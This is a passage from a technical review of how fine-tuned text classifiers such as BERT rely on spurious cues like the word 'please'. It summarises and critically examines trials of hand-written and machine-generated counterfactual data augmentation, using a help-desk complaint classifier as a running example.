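Bihani and Rayz, in *The Reliability Paradox*, looked for this pattern in five fine-tuned transformers on eight datasets. They counted a prediction as based on a shortcut if the words that influenced it most were also among those most strongly associated with the predicted label. For BERT on news topics, 97.2% of predictions met this definition, while the calibration error was only 0.01. They report that models with lower calibration errors generally relied more on shortcuts.

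Their definition is too broad to measure reliance on spurious cues, because it counts "awesome" as a shortcut for positive sentiment. Some of the calibration figures are also hard to believe. BERT's calibration error on SST-2 is reported as 0.44, although its F1 score was above 90%. A two-class classifier always gives its chosen label a probability of at least 50%, so an error that large would mean BERT was barely confident in most of its correct predictions, which would be unusual after fine-tuning. A model can have low calibration error on familiar data and still rely completely on a cue. The help-desk calculation supports this main point better than the reported trend across models does.

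### Missed cues and side effects of edits

An insertion test for "please" cannot reveal that the classifier relies on greetings or message length. UNMASK covers more cues, but each has to be a rule that a short program can check. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this excludes topic, style and anything else that depends on meaning. It would therefore miss politeness expressed without a standard marker. Testing markers one at a time also misses combinations. The classifier might be unaffected by "sorry" or "please" alone but change its prediction when a message contains both, and ten markers already form 45 pairs to test.

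Edits also change more than the intended cue. Adding "please" makes a message longer, and in a command it can turn a demand into a milder request. If the message then reads as less of a complaint, a changed prediction may be correct. Tran had a language model compare the original and edited versions, and it rated the meaning unchanged for every formatting edit but for only 74% of word-level edits such as typos and synonyms. The rate was also low for edits that put an emotional remark or a persona in front of the text. These additions resemble the courtesies customers add to their messages.

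The company can check for this by asking people to label the edited complaints, mixed with unedited ones. Suppose they now label 4 of the 16 flipped messages "other". The classifier would have been right to change those labels, and the flip rate due to error would be 12/200, or 6%. The messages edited with "also" need the same check, or the comparison would favour "please".

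## Trials of hand-written counterfactual examples

When an insertion test shows that a classifier relies on "please", one possible remedy is to have people write the missing counterexamples. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked people to edit each training text just enough to change its label, and then trained classifiers on both versions. Researchers call the combined set counterfactually augmented data. Contrast sets use the same kind of edit to test a classifier instead of training it.

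### One polite complaint

Suppose a help-desk editor has to turn this complaint into a message that is not a complaint: "My kettle arrived broken. Could you please send another?" Changing "broken" to "quickly" is enough to change the label, and "please" is in both versions.

In a simple classifier that adds up one weight per word, the scores for the two messages differ only by the weights of "broken" and "quickly", so the weight of "please" can't help separate them. At the start of training, the complaint shifts the weight of "please" towards "complaint" and the edited message shifts it back by the same amount, so only the weights of "broken" and "quickly" have a net change.

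The same cancellation happens over the whole archive. In the original data, "please" appears in 100 complaints and 600 other messages. If editors add a label-reversed copy of all 2,000 messages without changing that word, it will appear in 700 messages of each class and be absent from 1,300 of each, so it will no longer predict the class. Editing only the messages that contain "please" would not be enough, because the 900 complaints and 400 other messages without it would still make its absence a sign of a complaint.

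An editor who turns a friendly request into a complaint may well delete "please". If editors did this in 200 of the 600 cases, 700 of the 1,200 messages with the word would be non-complaints. That is 58%, compared with 86% before editing, so the cue would be much weaker but still there. "Thank you" could cause more trouble, since editors might add it when they turn complaints into other messages.

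### The edited reviews and sentence pairs

Kaushik and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to edit 2,500 IMDb film reviews, half of them positive. They asked the workers to make the opposite label apply, keep the review coherent and change nothing unnecessary. Some workers replaced adjectives or changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". Others suggested sarcasm by putting words such as "deep" in quotation marks. After quality checks, 2,440 pairs of original and edited reviews remained, with 1,707 for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

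The researchers trained five kinds of classifier, from word-counting models to BERT-base. These are the accuracies of BERT and of a BiLSTM without pre-training:

| Training reviews | BiLSTM, original reviews | BiLSTM, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 edited | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
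| Both (3,414) | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,414 original | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 original | 86.3% | 68.0% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 original and 1,707 edited | 88.7% | 79.5% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

The third and fourth rows give the fairest comparison because their training sets are the same size. Including edited reviews in training raised accuracy on edited test reviews by 32.4 points for the BiLSTM and 9.0 points for BERT. It lowered BERT's accuracy on original reviews by 1.7 points. BERT had less to gain because it already classified most of the edited reviews correctly.

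These gains probably overstate the benefit of training on edited reviews. The same pool of workers, following the same instructions, wrote the edited reviews for both training and testing, so a classifier trained on edits was trained on the same style it is tested on. That style is recognisable, since BERT distinguished edited reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy.

The weights of a linear classifier give more direct evidence about cues. After training on the original reviews, the classifier treated "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one. Editors left such words alone, so the words no longer predicted sentiment in the combined data. The same should happen to "please", though Kaushik and colleagues did not run this check on BERT.

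They also had workers edit pairs from SNLI, the language inference dataset. Some edited the first sentence and others the second, aiming in each case for both of the other two labels. Every original pair therefore has four edited versions, and the training set has 1,666 original and 6,664 edited pairs. These are BERT's results:

| Training pairs | Original pairs | First sentence edited | Second sentence edited |
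|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8,300 original and edited | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

With training sets of equal size, the edits raised accuracy by 20 points on pairs with an edited first sentence but by only 3.5 on the others. A likely reason is that SNLI's second sentences often contain clues to the label, such as the word "no". When an editor changes only the first sentence, the same second sentence appears with two different labels, so a model that uses only the second sentence gets conflicting examples. A BiLSTM given only the second sentences scored 60.2% on original pairs after training on 8,300 such pairs, and 44.0% after training on the mixed set. Always choosing the most common label would score 34.7%.

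### Gains on other sources

Texts that nobody edited, from sources absent in training, are a better test of whether the method reduces reliance on spurious cues. Kaushik and colleagues compared classifiers trained on 3,414 original film reviews with classifiers trained on the same number of original and edited ones:

| Test texts | BiLSTM, originals only | BiLSTM, with edits | BERT, originals only | BERT, with edits |
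|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 65.9% | 82.7% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Tweets | 55.3% | 68.7% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 78.0% | 86.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The edits helped in 14 of 15 comparisons across all five kinds of classifier. BERT gained about four to five points, which is less than the BiLSTM gained but would still matter to a company. *CREST* (2023) also reports that hand-written edits improved results on every out-of-domain test for another sentiment classifier, which first selects the words it will use.

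Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, extended the comparison to sexism and hate speech. They replaced part of the original training data with edited texts, which kept the size constant, and left edited texts out of the tests. These are the macro F1 scores for BERT, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Same source, originals only | Same source, with edits | New source, originals only | New source, with edits |
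|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

In each task, the edits lowered scores on the familiar source and raised them on the new one, as one would expect if the edits weakened cues that work only on the training source. The important words in logistic regression models were consistent with this explanation. Without edits, they included "script" for sentiment and "football" for sexism, while emotional and gendered words mattered more in the models trained with edits. Sen and colleagues used logistic regression for this analysis because they did not trust the available methods for summarising which words BERT uses.

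One of their tests, which resembles an insertion test, replaced names in the test texts with other names, which should not affect the label. F1 fell by at most two points with or without edited training data. BERT evidently did not rely much on names even without the edits, so the test provides little evidence that the edits made it less sensitive to them.

### No gain in language inference

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested language inference models on new sources, which Kaushik and colleagues had not done. They trained RoBERTa-base on the 8,300 original and edited pairs, on the 1,700 originals alone, or on one of five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. They then tested the models on MultiNLI, whose texts come from ten other sources.

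Models trained with the edits did better than models trained on the 1,700 originals, but no better than models trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. The improvement over the originals could therefore be due to having more data of any kind.

One test appends "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair, which adds a negation without changing the correct label. Models trained on the 1,700 originals plus 6,600 edited examples did worse on this test than models trained on the originals alone.

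Huang and colleagues point to a lack of variety. An edited pair repeats most of its original, so the edited set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an ordinary set of the same size. The original pairs alone contained 21,500.

This trial and the sentiment trial each compared sets of equal size, so unequal sets within a trial can't explain why the two disagree. The trials used different tasks, models and amounts of data, and later experiments suggest that the model and the amount of data matter.

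### Incomplete edits

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, argue that edits can teach a model to ignore useful features along with spurious ones. In their example, a premise describes two children eating pizza, and an editor changes the hypothesis from "the two children are eating something" to "the two children are drinking something". The label changes with the verb, while "two" stays the same in both versions, as "please" does in the help desk example. But "two" is not spurious, because changing it to "three" would also have changed the label. A model trained only on verb edits may therefore neglect numbers.

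They formalise this with a linear model. The label y is 1 or −1. The robust features, which should determine the prediction, have an average of yμᵣ, and the spurious features have an average of yμₛ, both with random noise of variance 1. An ideal edit shifts every robust feature by −2yμᵣ, which gives it the average of the opposite class, and leaves the spurious features unchanged. When the original and edited examples are combined, the spurious features no longer correlate with the label, and least-squares training gives them a weight of zero.

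If the edits change only some of the robust features, the others also get a weight of zero. Let μᵣ and μₛ both have length 1, and let a be the edited features' share of the squared length of μᵣ. Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference from the ideal model's output on data where the spurious features are random. They state that incomplete edits give a larger error than no edits if

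a < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.77

The definitions in the paper seem to lead to a lower threshold. By direct calculation, the error is 1/6 without edits and (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)) with incomplete edits, so incomplete edits increase the error when a is below 0.5. With either threshold, editing only a small part of what matters can be worse than not editing.

To see whether this happens with real edits, Joshi and He sorted Kaushik and colleagues' sentence pairs by type of edit. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on each type. For comparison, they trained it on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. These are average accuracies over five runs:

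| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Phrases replaced | Numbers changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

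Training on inserted words raised accuracy on other insertions by 4 points but lowered it on changed negations by 14. Training on replaced words lowered accuracy on every other type of change. Training on replaced phrases transferred better, probably because this broad category overlaps with several others. Results for the same training data varied by up to 5 points between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

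Narrow edits can also improve accuracy. In a second experiment, on yes/no questions about a passage, Joshi and He replaced 683 of 9,427 training examples with edits of one type. When those edits replaced single words, accuracy rose on all five types of edit they tested, including from 61.0% to 70.8% on edits that changed numbers.

They then trained models on SNLI edits and tested them on MultiNLI, as Huang and colleagues had done. With the total fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy rose as the edits covered more types. When they used all types and added more data, the edits helped only up to about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, ordinary pairs gave better results, presumably because they kept adding new features while the editors kept making similar changes.

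The benefit also depended on pre-training. BERT scored 60.2% on MultiNLI when trained with edits and 59.7% when trained on ordinary pairs, a difference within the variation between runs. RoBERTa, which had more pre-training, scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% with ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues used RoBERTa and 8,300 examples, so both the model and the number of examples made a benefit from edits less likely in their trial. DistilBERT learned from BERT, so it may respond more like BERT than like RoBERTa, but none of these trials included it.

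### Edits that strengthen a cue

Editors have habits too, and these can add to the bias their edits are supposed to remove. Inserting "not" is often the easiest way to make one sentence contradict another. Joshi and He found that most of the original SNLI pairs with "no", "not" or "n't" in the second sentence were contradictions, and that the share was higher once the edited pairs were included.

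The models learned the associations in their training data. On the test that appends "and false is not true", RoBERTa scored 57.5% after training on ordinary pairs and 49.6% after training with edits. On ordinary MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, it scored 63.3% without edits and 55.7% with them. The edits also strengthened the association between shared words and the label "follows". Whether or not they were trained with edits, the models correctly labeled fewer than 10% of the HANS pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

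A related problem arises when the edited word is relevant but not sufficient. In one of the sexism pairs, an editor made "Females should not commentate on sport" harmless by changing "Females" to "AI". From many such edits, a classifier could learn that gendered words are themselves evidence of sexism. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, checked for this with tweets that contain gendered or identity words and with HateCheck. These are BERT's error rates:

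| Test posts | Harmless posts flagged, originals only | Harmless posts flagged, with edits | Harmful posts missed, originals only | Harmful posts missed, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, tweets | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Sexism, tweets | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |
| Sexism, HateCheck posts about women | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |

In three of the four tests, the edits led BERT to flag more harmless posts and miss fewer harmful ones. Some of the change is therefore BERT flagging more posts regardless of their content. On the tweets, the average of the two error rates still fell by 5 to 7 points. On the HateCheck posts about women, it stayed at about 45% because the increase in one error rate offset the decrease in the other.

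The exception was hate speech on HateCheck, where both error rates fell. Sen and colleagues found that the model trained with edits correctly classified friendly posts such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" as not hateful. They suggest this is because 55% of the hate-speech edits changed emotional words, which would train a model to use what a post expresses about a group as well as which group it names.

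The type of edit also mattered. On HateCheck, models trained only on edits to identity or gendered words had the highest rate of false alarms. For hate speech, a mixture of edits reduced false alarms without lowering F1. In the 2021 study, a mixture also gave the best hate-speech results on the new source, but edits to gendered words worked best for sexism. A developer who chose edits by F1 alone could therefore pick the ones that cause the most false alarms.

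### Costs and fair comparisons

Hand edits are slow and expensive. Workers in Kaushik and colleagues' pilot studies took about five minutes to edit a film review and four to edit a sentence, and the whole project cost $10,778. At the project's rate of $0.65 per edit, editing the help desk's 2,000 messages would cost $1,300. It would take about 167 hours at five minutes each, though short messages might take less time.

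Whether hand-written edits are worthwhile depends on what an ordinary example costs. In language inference, someone has to write a new sentence for every ordinary example, and Huang and colleagues cite research suggesting that this takes about as long as editing an old one. They also cite a question-answering trial in which edits had no advantage over new examples unless the edits were cheaper to produce. At a help desk, by contrast, customers write the messages for free and staff only have to label them. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.15 for each check of a label, which made one edit as expensive as four checks. For a help desk, comparing equal numbers of edits and ordinary examples would therefore overstate the value of the edits.

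More messages from the same archive would not weaken the cue, and the film-review results suggest that more original data can only partly replace edits. Raising the number of original reviews from 1,707 to 19,000 improved BERT's accuracy on edited reviews from 82.2% to 88.3%, and adding 1,707 edited reviews raised it further to 93.9%. Part of that further gain may come from the model's familiarity with the style of the edits.

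A company could answer the question for its own mail by comparing three training sets: the original messages, the originals plus 2,000 edited messages, and the originals plus as many newly labelled messages as it could buy for the cost of the edits. A fourth set, with 2,000 newly labelled messages added, would separate the effect of editing from that of price. The company could then measure accuracy on another department's mail and the flip rate for "please" to see whether the edits had weakened the cue or only added data. The trials described here report accuracy, F1 and error rates, but not flip rates.

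Different people notice different things when they edit. When two workers edited the same film review, both changed only about a quarter of the positions that either one changed. But Joshi and He's results suggest that collecting more edits under the same instructions adds little variety. A company could instead assign each editor a different kind of change, such as a late delivery for one and a billing mistake for another. It could also allow larger changes. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, found that looser edits written by a language model outperformed the hand-written ones in some settings.

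Researchers still use the hand-edited sets. *PairCFR* (2024) trains models on both of Kaushik and colleagues' collections with a method that compares the two versions of each text. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) extends the SNLI edits to other languages but uses them to test models trained on machine-made examples, so it does not replicate the original training experiment.

Recounting the politeness markers in each class before training takes very little time, whoever writes the edits. If "please" is now balanced but "thank you" has become more common among non-complaints, the editors have replaced one cue with another.

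## Trials of machine-made augmentation

A program can edit training texts at almost no cost, and a language model can write thousands of new messages far more cheaply than people can. But nobody reads most of the results, so wrong labels and new cues can get into the training data unnoticed. None of the trials below involved DistilBERT or politeness markers, though two trained other small distilled models.

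### Inserting or deleting "please"

The simplest remedy adds or removes the cue and keeps the label, so the classes stay the same size. At the help desk, "please" occurs in 100 of the 1,000 complaints and 600 of the 1,000 other messages. A program could insert the word into 500 complaints, so that 600 messages in each class contain it, or delete it from 500 of the other messages, so that 100 in each class do. Any mixture of insertions and deletions would also take 500 edits, because each edit reduces the difference by one.

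Adding new polite complaints takes more work, because each one also enlarges the class of complaints. The number needed, x, has to satisfy

(100 + x) / (1,000 + x) = 0.6

which gives 0.4x = 500, or x = 1,250. Complaints then make up 2,250 of 3,250 messages. Their share is 69% among messages with "please" and 69% among those without it, so the word no longer predicts the label. But the class imbalance will lead the classifier to call too many messages complaints in a department where the classes are equal.

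Adding edited copies to both classes avoids this imbalance. The company could keep all the original messages and add copies of 500 complaints with "please" inserted and 500 non-complaints with it deleted. Each class would then have 1,500 messages, 600 of them with the word. Inserting "please" into every complaint would be a mistake, because only non-complaints would then lack the word.

Equal counts are not enough if the program always inserts the word in the same place, since a fine-tuned transformer can tell one construction from another. Suppose a quarter of the messages with "please" in each class contain "could you please", and the program makes all 500 insertions after "could you":

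| Construction | Complaints | Others | Share that are complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Could you please", before | 25 | 150 | 14% |
| "Please" elsewhere, before | 75 | 450 | 14% |
| "Could you please", after | 525 | 150 | 78% |
| "Please" elsewhere, after | 75 | 450 | 14% |

"Please" is now balanced overall, but "could you please" has become a sign of a complaint, and "please" elsewhere predicts the label exactly as well as before. The program should therefore spread its insertions across constructions in the same proportions as "please" has in the other class. Deleting "please" usually leaves a natural sentence, but it turns "Please send a replacement" into a blunt command, so it could make blunt commands a sign of non-complaints.

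### Antonyms

Reversing the label is harder for a program, because it has to know which words determine the label. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, replaced such words with their antonyms. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a logistic regression classifier on word counts, and take the words with large weights as candidates.
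2. For each candidate, search for two texts with opposite labels that are nearly the same once the program removes a candidate word from each. "Fantastic film" and "Terrible film" are a perfect match.
3. Keep the candidate if its best match has a similarity above 0.95, measured with BERT's vectors.
4. Look up antonyms, and accept only those whose weight has the opposite sign. "Boring" has a weight of −2.592 and "interesting" has 0.734, so this pair qualifies.
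5. In each training text, replace all the chosen words with antonyms and reverse the label.

In Kindle book reviews, "free" occurred mostly in negative ones, although a free book can be good. The program made "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" positive by changing "boring" to "interesting", so that "free" occurred in both classes. The same happens with "please" when a human editor reverses a complaint but keeps that word.

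Wang and Culotta trained on 1,707 film reviews, on about 8,200 sentences from those reviews, and on 10,000 sentences from Kindle reviews. When trained on the original data alone, the classifier was 10 to 37 points less accurate on hand-edited test texts than on ordinary ones. Adding the antonym versions raised accuracy on the edited texts by 12 to 25 points. When people supplied the important words instead, about 50 words were enough to match a classifier trained with 1,700 hand-edited reviews.

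A fine-tuned transformer would probably gain less from this augmentation. The classifier in this trial used only word counts, whereas BERT classified most of Kaushik and colleagues' hand-edited reviews correctly even without training on edits. The test also favours the method, because people who edit reviews often swap one adjective for its opposite, as the program does.

The method balances a cue only if the program can reverse most of the texts that contain it. If it could reverse a share c of the help desk's messages, "please" would occur in 100 + 600c complaints and 600 + 100c other messages. With c = 0.5, those counts are 400 and 650, so 62% of the messages with "please" would still be non-complaints. The share is likely to be low at a help desk because a complaint, unlike a positive or negative review, has no single opposite. The opposite could be praise, a question or an order. A complaint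 such as "the parcel never came" also contains no word with a useful antonym.

### Sensitivity to an edit and the benefit of training on it

Training on an edit can help only if the model responds to it. *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2021) tests whether the strength of the response predicts the benefit. It uses eight kinds of noise, including typos, doubled punctuation, shuffled words and digits in place of letters.

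For each kind they measured its "learnability", or how easily a model learns to detect it. They gave every training text a random label, 0 or 1, and added the noise to a share p of the texts labelled 1. Because the labels are random, the noise is the only thing that can predict them. After training, they took the test texts labelled 1 and computed

learnability = accuracy with the noise − accuracy without it

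If the model detects the noise perfectly, it labels every noisy text 1 and every clean text 0, so the difference is 100% − 0%, or 1; if it has learned nothing, the difference is 0. Zhang and colleagues repeated this with values of p from 0.1% to 100% and combined the results into one score that gives extra weight to low values of p, where the kinds of noise differed most.

They then trained each model on the real labels, tested it on noisy texts, and trained it again with noisy copies added. The models were BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and an older recurrent network, each trained on datasets of 50,000 texts. These are the rank correlations between learnability and the two outcomes:

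| Outcome | IMDb | Yelp | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy when the test texts are noisy | −0.64 | −0.82 | −0.70 |
| Gain on noisy texts from training on noisy copies | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

So the noise that a model detected most easily did the most damage at first, and training on it brought the largest gains. The gains were partly limited by the initial damage, because a model that loses one point to typos can recover only about one point. Zhang and colleagues argue that this does not fully explain the pattern, but they acknowledge that they have not shown the relationship to be causal. They also did not examine whether the noisy copies lowered accuracy on clean texts.

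For the help desk, this suggests running the insertion test before any augmentation. In the invented example, "please" itself made the classifier miss about 5.5% of complaints. The new department has 700 polite complaints, so completely removing the word's effect would correct about 39 of its 2,000 messages, or 1.9 points of accuracy. If accuracy drops by much more than that in the new department, most of the loss has another cause.

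Zhang and colleagues' learnability score assumes that clean texts don't contain the noise, so they left doubled punctuation out of the Yelp analysis because reviewers already write "awesome!!". To use the score for "please", a company would need to make a small change, deleting every existing "please" before measuring how easily its model detects the word.

### Augmentation during distillation

Generated texts can help train a small student model even without labels, because the teacher model can label them. In *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation*, Stacey and Rei (2023) trained models on SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, and tested them on the other genres in MultiNLI.

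GPT-3 first wrote a sentence in one of four genres: magazine articles, travel guides, fiction and government websites. The prompt described the genre but included no example from it. GPT-3 then wrote further sentences meant to follow from the first, contradict it or do neither. This produced 47,955 sentence pairs, and generating the text for all the experiments cost about $100.

GPT-3's sentences often failed to have the intended relation to the first one, so Stacey and Rei discarded the intended labels. They first fine-tuned the student on SNLI in the ordinary way. Then they trained it to match the probabilities of a fine-tuned teacher on both the SNLI pairs and the generated ones, with the loss

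Σ (p − q)²

where p is the student's probability for a label, q is the teacher's, and the sum runs over all labels and examples. If the student gives the three labels 80%, 10% and 10% and the teacher gives them 60%, 30% and 10%, the loss is 0.04 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.08. This is a different stage from the distillation that produced DistilBERT, which took place during pre-training.

The main trial used BERT as the teacher and TinyBERT, with 4.4 million parameters, as the student. "SNLI-hard" consists of test pairs that go against common cues in SNLI. The "targeted" MultiNLI set contains the four genres and telephone conversations, while the "other" set contains five genres that GPT-3 was never prompted to imitate.

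| Training | SNLI | SNLI-hard | MultiNLI, targeted | MultiNLI, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT, ordinary | 78.3% | 57.0% | 54.2% | 55.5% |
| Ordinary, plus generated pairs with GPT-3's labels | 78.2% | 56.7% | 45.6% | 46.5% |
| Distillation on SNLI only | 80.3% | 60.0% | 55.8% | 57.7% |
| Distillation, plus generated pairs | 80.5% | 60.3% | 57.2% | 59.9% |
| BERT teacher | 90.6% | 80.3% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

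Training on the generated pairs with GPT-3's own labels lowered accuracy on new genres by about nine points but left accuracy on SNLI almost unchanged, so testing only on SNLI would have missed the problem. Labeling the same pairs with the teacher's probabilities instead raised accuracy on new genres by 1.4 and 2.3 points over distillation alone. These are averages over ten training runs, and the gains are statistically significant. TinyBERT still trailed its teacher by at least 15 points.

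It is less clear whether imitating the target genres helped. The gain was larger on the genres that GPT-3 had not imitated. Stacey and Rei compared their method with distillation on SNLI alone, so any large set of varied sentences might have had the same effect. A fairer baseline would include the same number of extra generated image captions.

The generated pairs also barely changed accuracy on SNLI-hard. Text from new genres helps with unfamiliar content, but it doesn't necessarily contain counterexamples. To improve on SNLI-hard, Stacey and Rei had to repeat training pairs that the student had misclassified, which raised accuracy from 60.0% to 65.9%. Repetition alone lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by almost two points, but combining it with the generated pairs improved accuracy on both datasets.

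The gain for a larger student, BERT, depended on the teacher. When BERT was also the teacher, the generated pairs added only about 0.4 points on MultiNLI. When DeBERTa was the teacher, they added 1.8 points. DeBERTa scored almost ten points above BERT on MultiNLI, so BERT had more to learn from it. DistilBERT, with 66 million parameters, is between TinyBERT and BERT in size, which gives some reason to expect a gain of one or two points.

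Stacey and Rei also targeted a specific cue, word overlap. Their student model was DistilRoBERTa, a close relative of DistilBERT with 83 million parameters, and the teacher was RoBERTa-large. They asked GPT-3 for a sentence containing a given conjunction, removed the conjunction, and shuffled the remaining words. GPT-3 then wrote a second sentence from those words, so each pair had high overlap whether or not one sentence followed from the other.

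| Training of DistilRoBERTa | Added pairs | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 83.8% | 59.9% |
| Distillation on MultiNLI | 0 | 84.1% | 61.8% |
| Distillation, plus overlap pairs | 4,695 | 84.3% | 65.1% |
| Distillation on the overlap pairs only | 4,695 | 81.6% | 68.3% |
| ComKD, an earlier augmentation method | 392,702 | 87.2% | 68.6% |

Adding a few thousand targeted pairs produced more than half the improvement of an earlier method that added nearly 84 times as many. But the version that scored 65.1% also used an ensemble of models, which may account for part of its gain over plain distillation. Repeating misclassified training pairs gave 65.9% without any generated text, so the overlap pairs had no clear advantage over that simpler method.

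A help desk could adapt this approach without a text generator, because the new department already has unlabelled mail. A larger fine-tuned model, the teacher, could provide probabilities for those messages, and DistilBERT could learn to match them. However, the teacher learned from the same archive, so it may rely on the same cue. If it gives a polite complaint only a 30% probability of being a complaint because of "please", DistilBERT will learn to do the same. The company should run the insertion test on the teacher first, because a teacher with a flip rate as high as DistilBERT's would mostly pass on the cue.

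### Counterfactuals from language models

A language model can reverse the meaning of a whole sentence, which swapping in antonyms from a list often can't do. In *SALAD*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write a version of each training text with the opposite label. They first removed all words of one part of speech at a time, such as all verbs, and measured how much a fine-tuned model's accuracy fell. They then gave GPT-4o-mini the words from the parts of speech that mattered and told it to change as little as possible.

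They also made a version of each text that kept its label, by masking random words from the parts of speech that did not matter. Besides the usual loss, they used a contrastive loss, which compares the three versions:

max(0, d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻) + m)

Here x is the original text, x⁺ the masked version, x⁻ the version with the opposite label, and d the distance between two texts' vectors. The loss is zero when d(x, x⁻) exceeds d(x, x⁺) by at least the margin m. The model therefore has to represent a small change in meaning as a large difference and the masking of unimportant words as a small one.

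The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 1,707 film reviews and averaged the results of three runs. For comparison, they included "easy data augmentation" (EDA), which randomly inserts, deletes and swaps words and replaces some with synonyms, without targeting any cue. The last column shows the average accuracy on restaurant reviews, food reviews, SST-2 and tweets.

| Added training data | Original reviews | Hand-edited reviews | Four other sources |
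|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 92.3% | 85.6% |
| Random edits (EDA) | 93.6% | 93.7% | 90.4% |
| Hand-written edits | 93.2% | 95.5% | 88.9% |
| SALAD | 93.8% | 95.9% | 92.2% |

SALAD did best on the other sources, but random edits produced 4.8 of its 6.5 points of improvement. Most of the gain therefore can't be credited to counterfactuals. Almost all the improvement was on SST-2 and tweets, which are much shorter than the training reviews, so part of it may come from better handling of short texts.

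In sexism detection, RoBERTa-large scored 49.2% on hand-edited texts when trained without augmentation, 37.7% with random edits and 88.5% with SALAD. The model had evidently relied on words that remained after an editor made a sexist sentence harmless, and only examples with reversed labels corrected this. On a separate sexism dataset, however, SALAD raised accuracy only from 81.0% to 83.4%. The hand-edited test shows that SALAD greatly reduced the model's reliance on these words, but that reliance seems to have caused few of its errors on ordinary texts.

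In language inference, augmentation improved accuracy only with the contrastive loss. RoBERTa's average accuracy on hard MultiNLI pairs was 73.6% without augmentation, 68.8% when it trained on GPT's counterfactuals without that loss, and 74.5% with the full method. A company that copied only the data generation could therefore end up with a worse classifier.

### Subjects, predicates and objects

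*COBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) makes larger changes to texts to get more variety than minimal edits allow. A language model divides a text into triples of subject, predicate and object, such as "their burger / feels / incredibly fresh". It changes the triples that determine the label and keeps those that contain spurious words. The program also shuffles or drops some of the remaining triples, and the model writes a new text from the result.

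To decide which words are spurious, CoBA fine-tunes several classifiers and finds the most important words for each. It treats a word as relevant if it is important to a majority of the classifiers, and as spurious if it is important only to a minority. This rule could fail for the most harmful cues. If every classifier learned from the same archive that "please" goes with non-complaints, CoBA would treat "please" as relevant. Developers can add suspected words to the spurious list by hand, but they have to know about the cue already.

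The reported gains are large, and some are hard to accept without replication:

| Test of BERT-base | No augmentation | CoBA |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.8% | 94.9% |
| IMDb | 91.5% | 95.4% |
| SNLI | 86.2% | 90.1% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% | 91.1% |
| Hand-edited IMDb reviews | 52.3% | 87.2% |
| Hand-edited SNLI pairs | 70.2% | 75.8% |

The 91.1% on MultiNLI would put BERT-base above RoBERTa-large, which scored 89.6% in Stacey and Rei's experiments. The 52.3% on hand-edited reviews is about 30 points below the 82.2% that Kaushik and colleagues got from BERT trained on only 1,707 original reviews. If the two tests are comparable, most of the 35-point gain comes from an unusually weak starting point.

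CoBA's results for new domains are inconclusive. A model trained on IMDb scored 63.2% on SST-2 without augmentation, 83.0% with ordinary paraphrases from a language model and 83.2% with CoBA. These figures are AUROC, not accuracy, and one of the rival methods' scores comes from a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar text, so they may measure how well the model detects that SST-2 is unfamiliar rather than how well it classifies sentiment. If they do measure sentiment classification, paraphrasing did nearly as well on SST-2 as the more elaborate CoBA. On Yelp, the two methods differed by 2.4 points.

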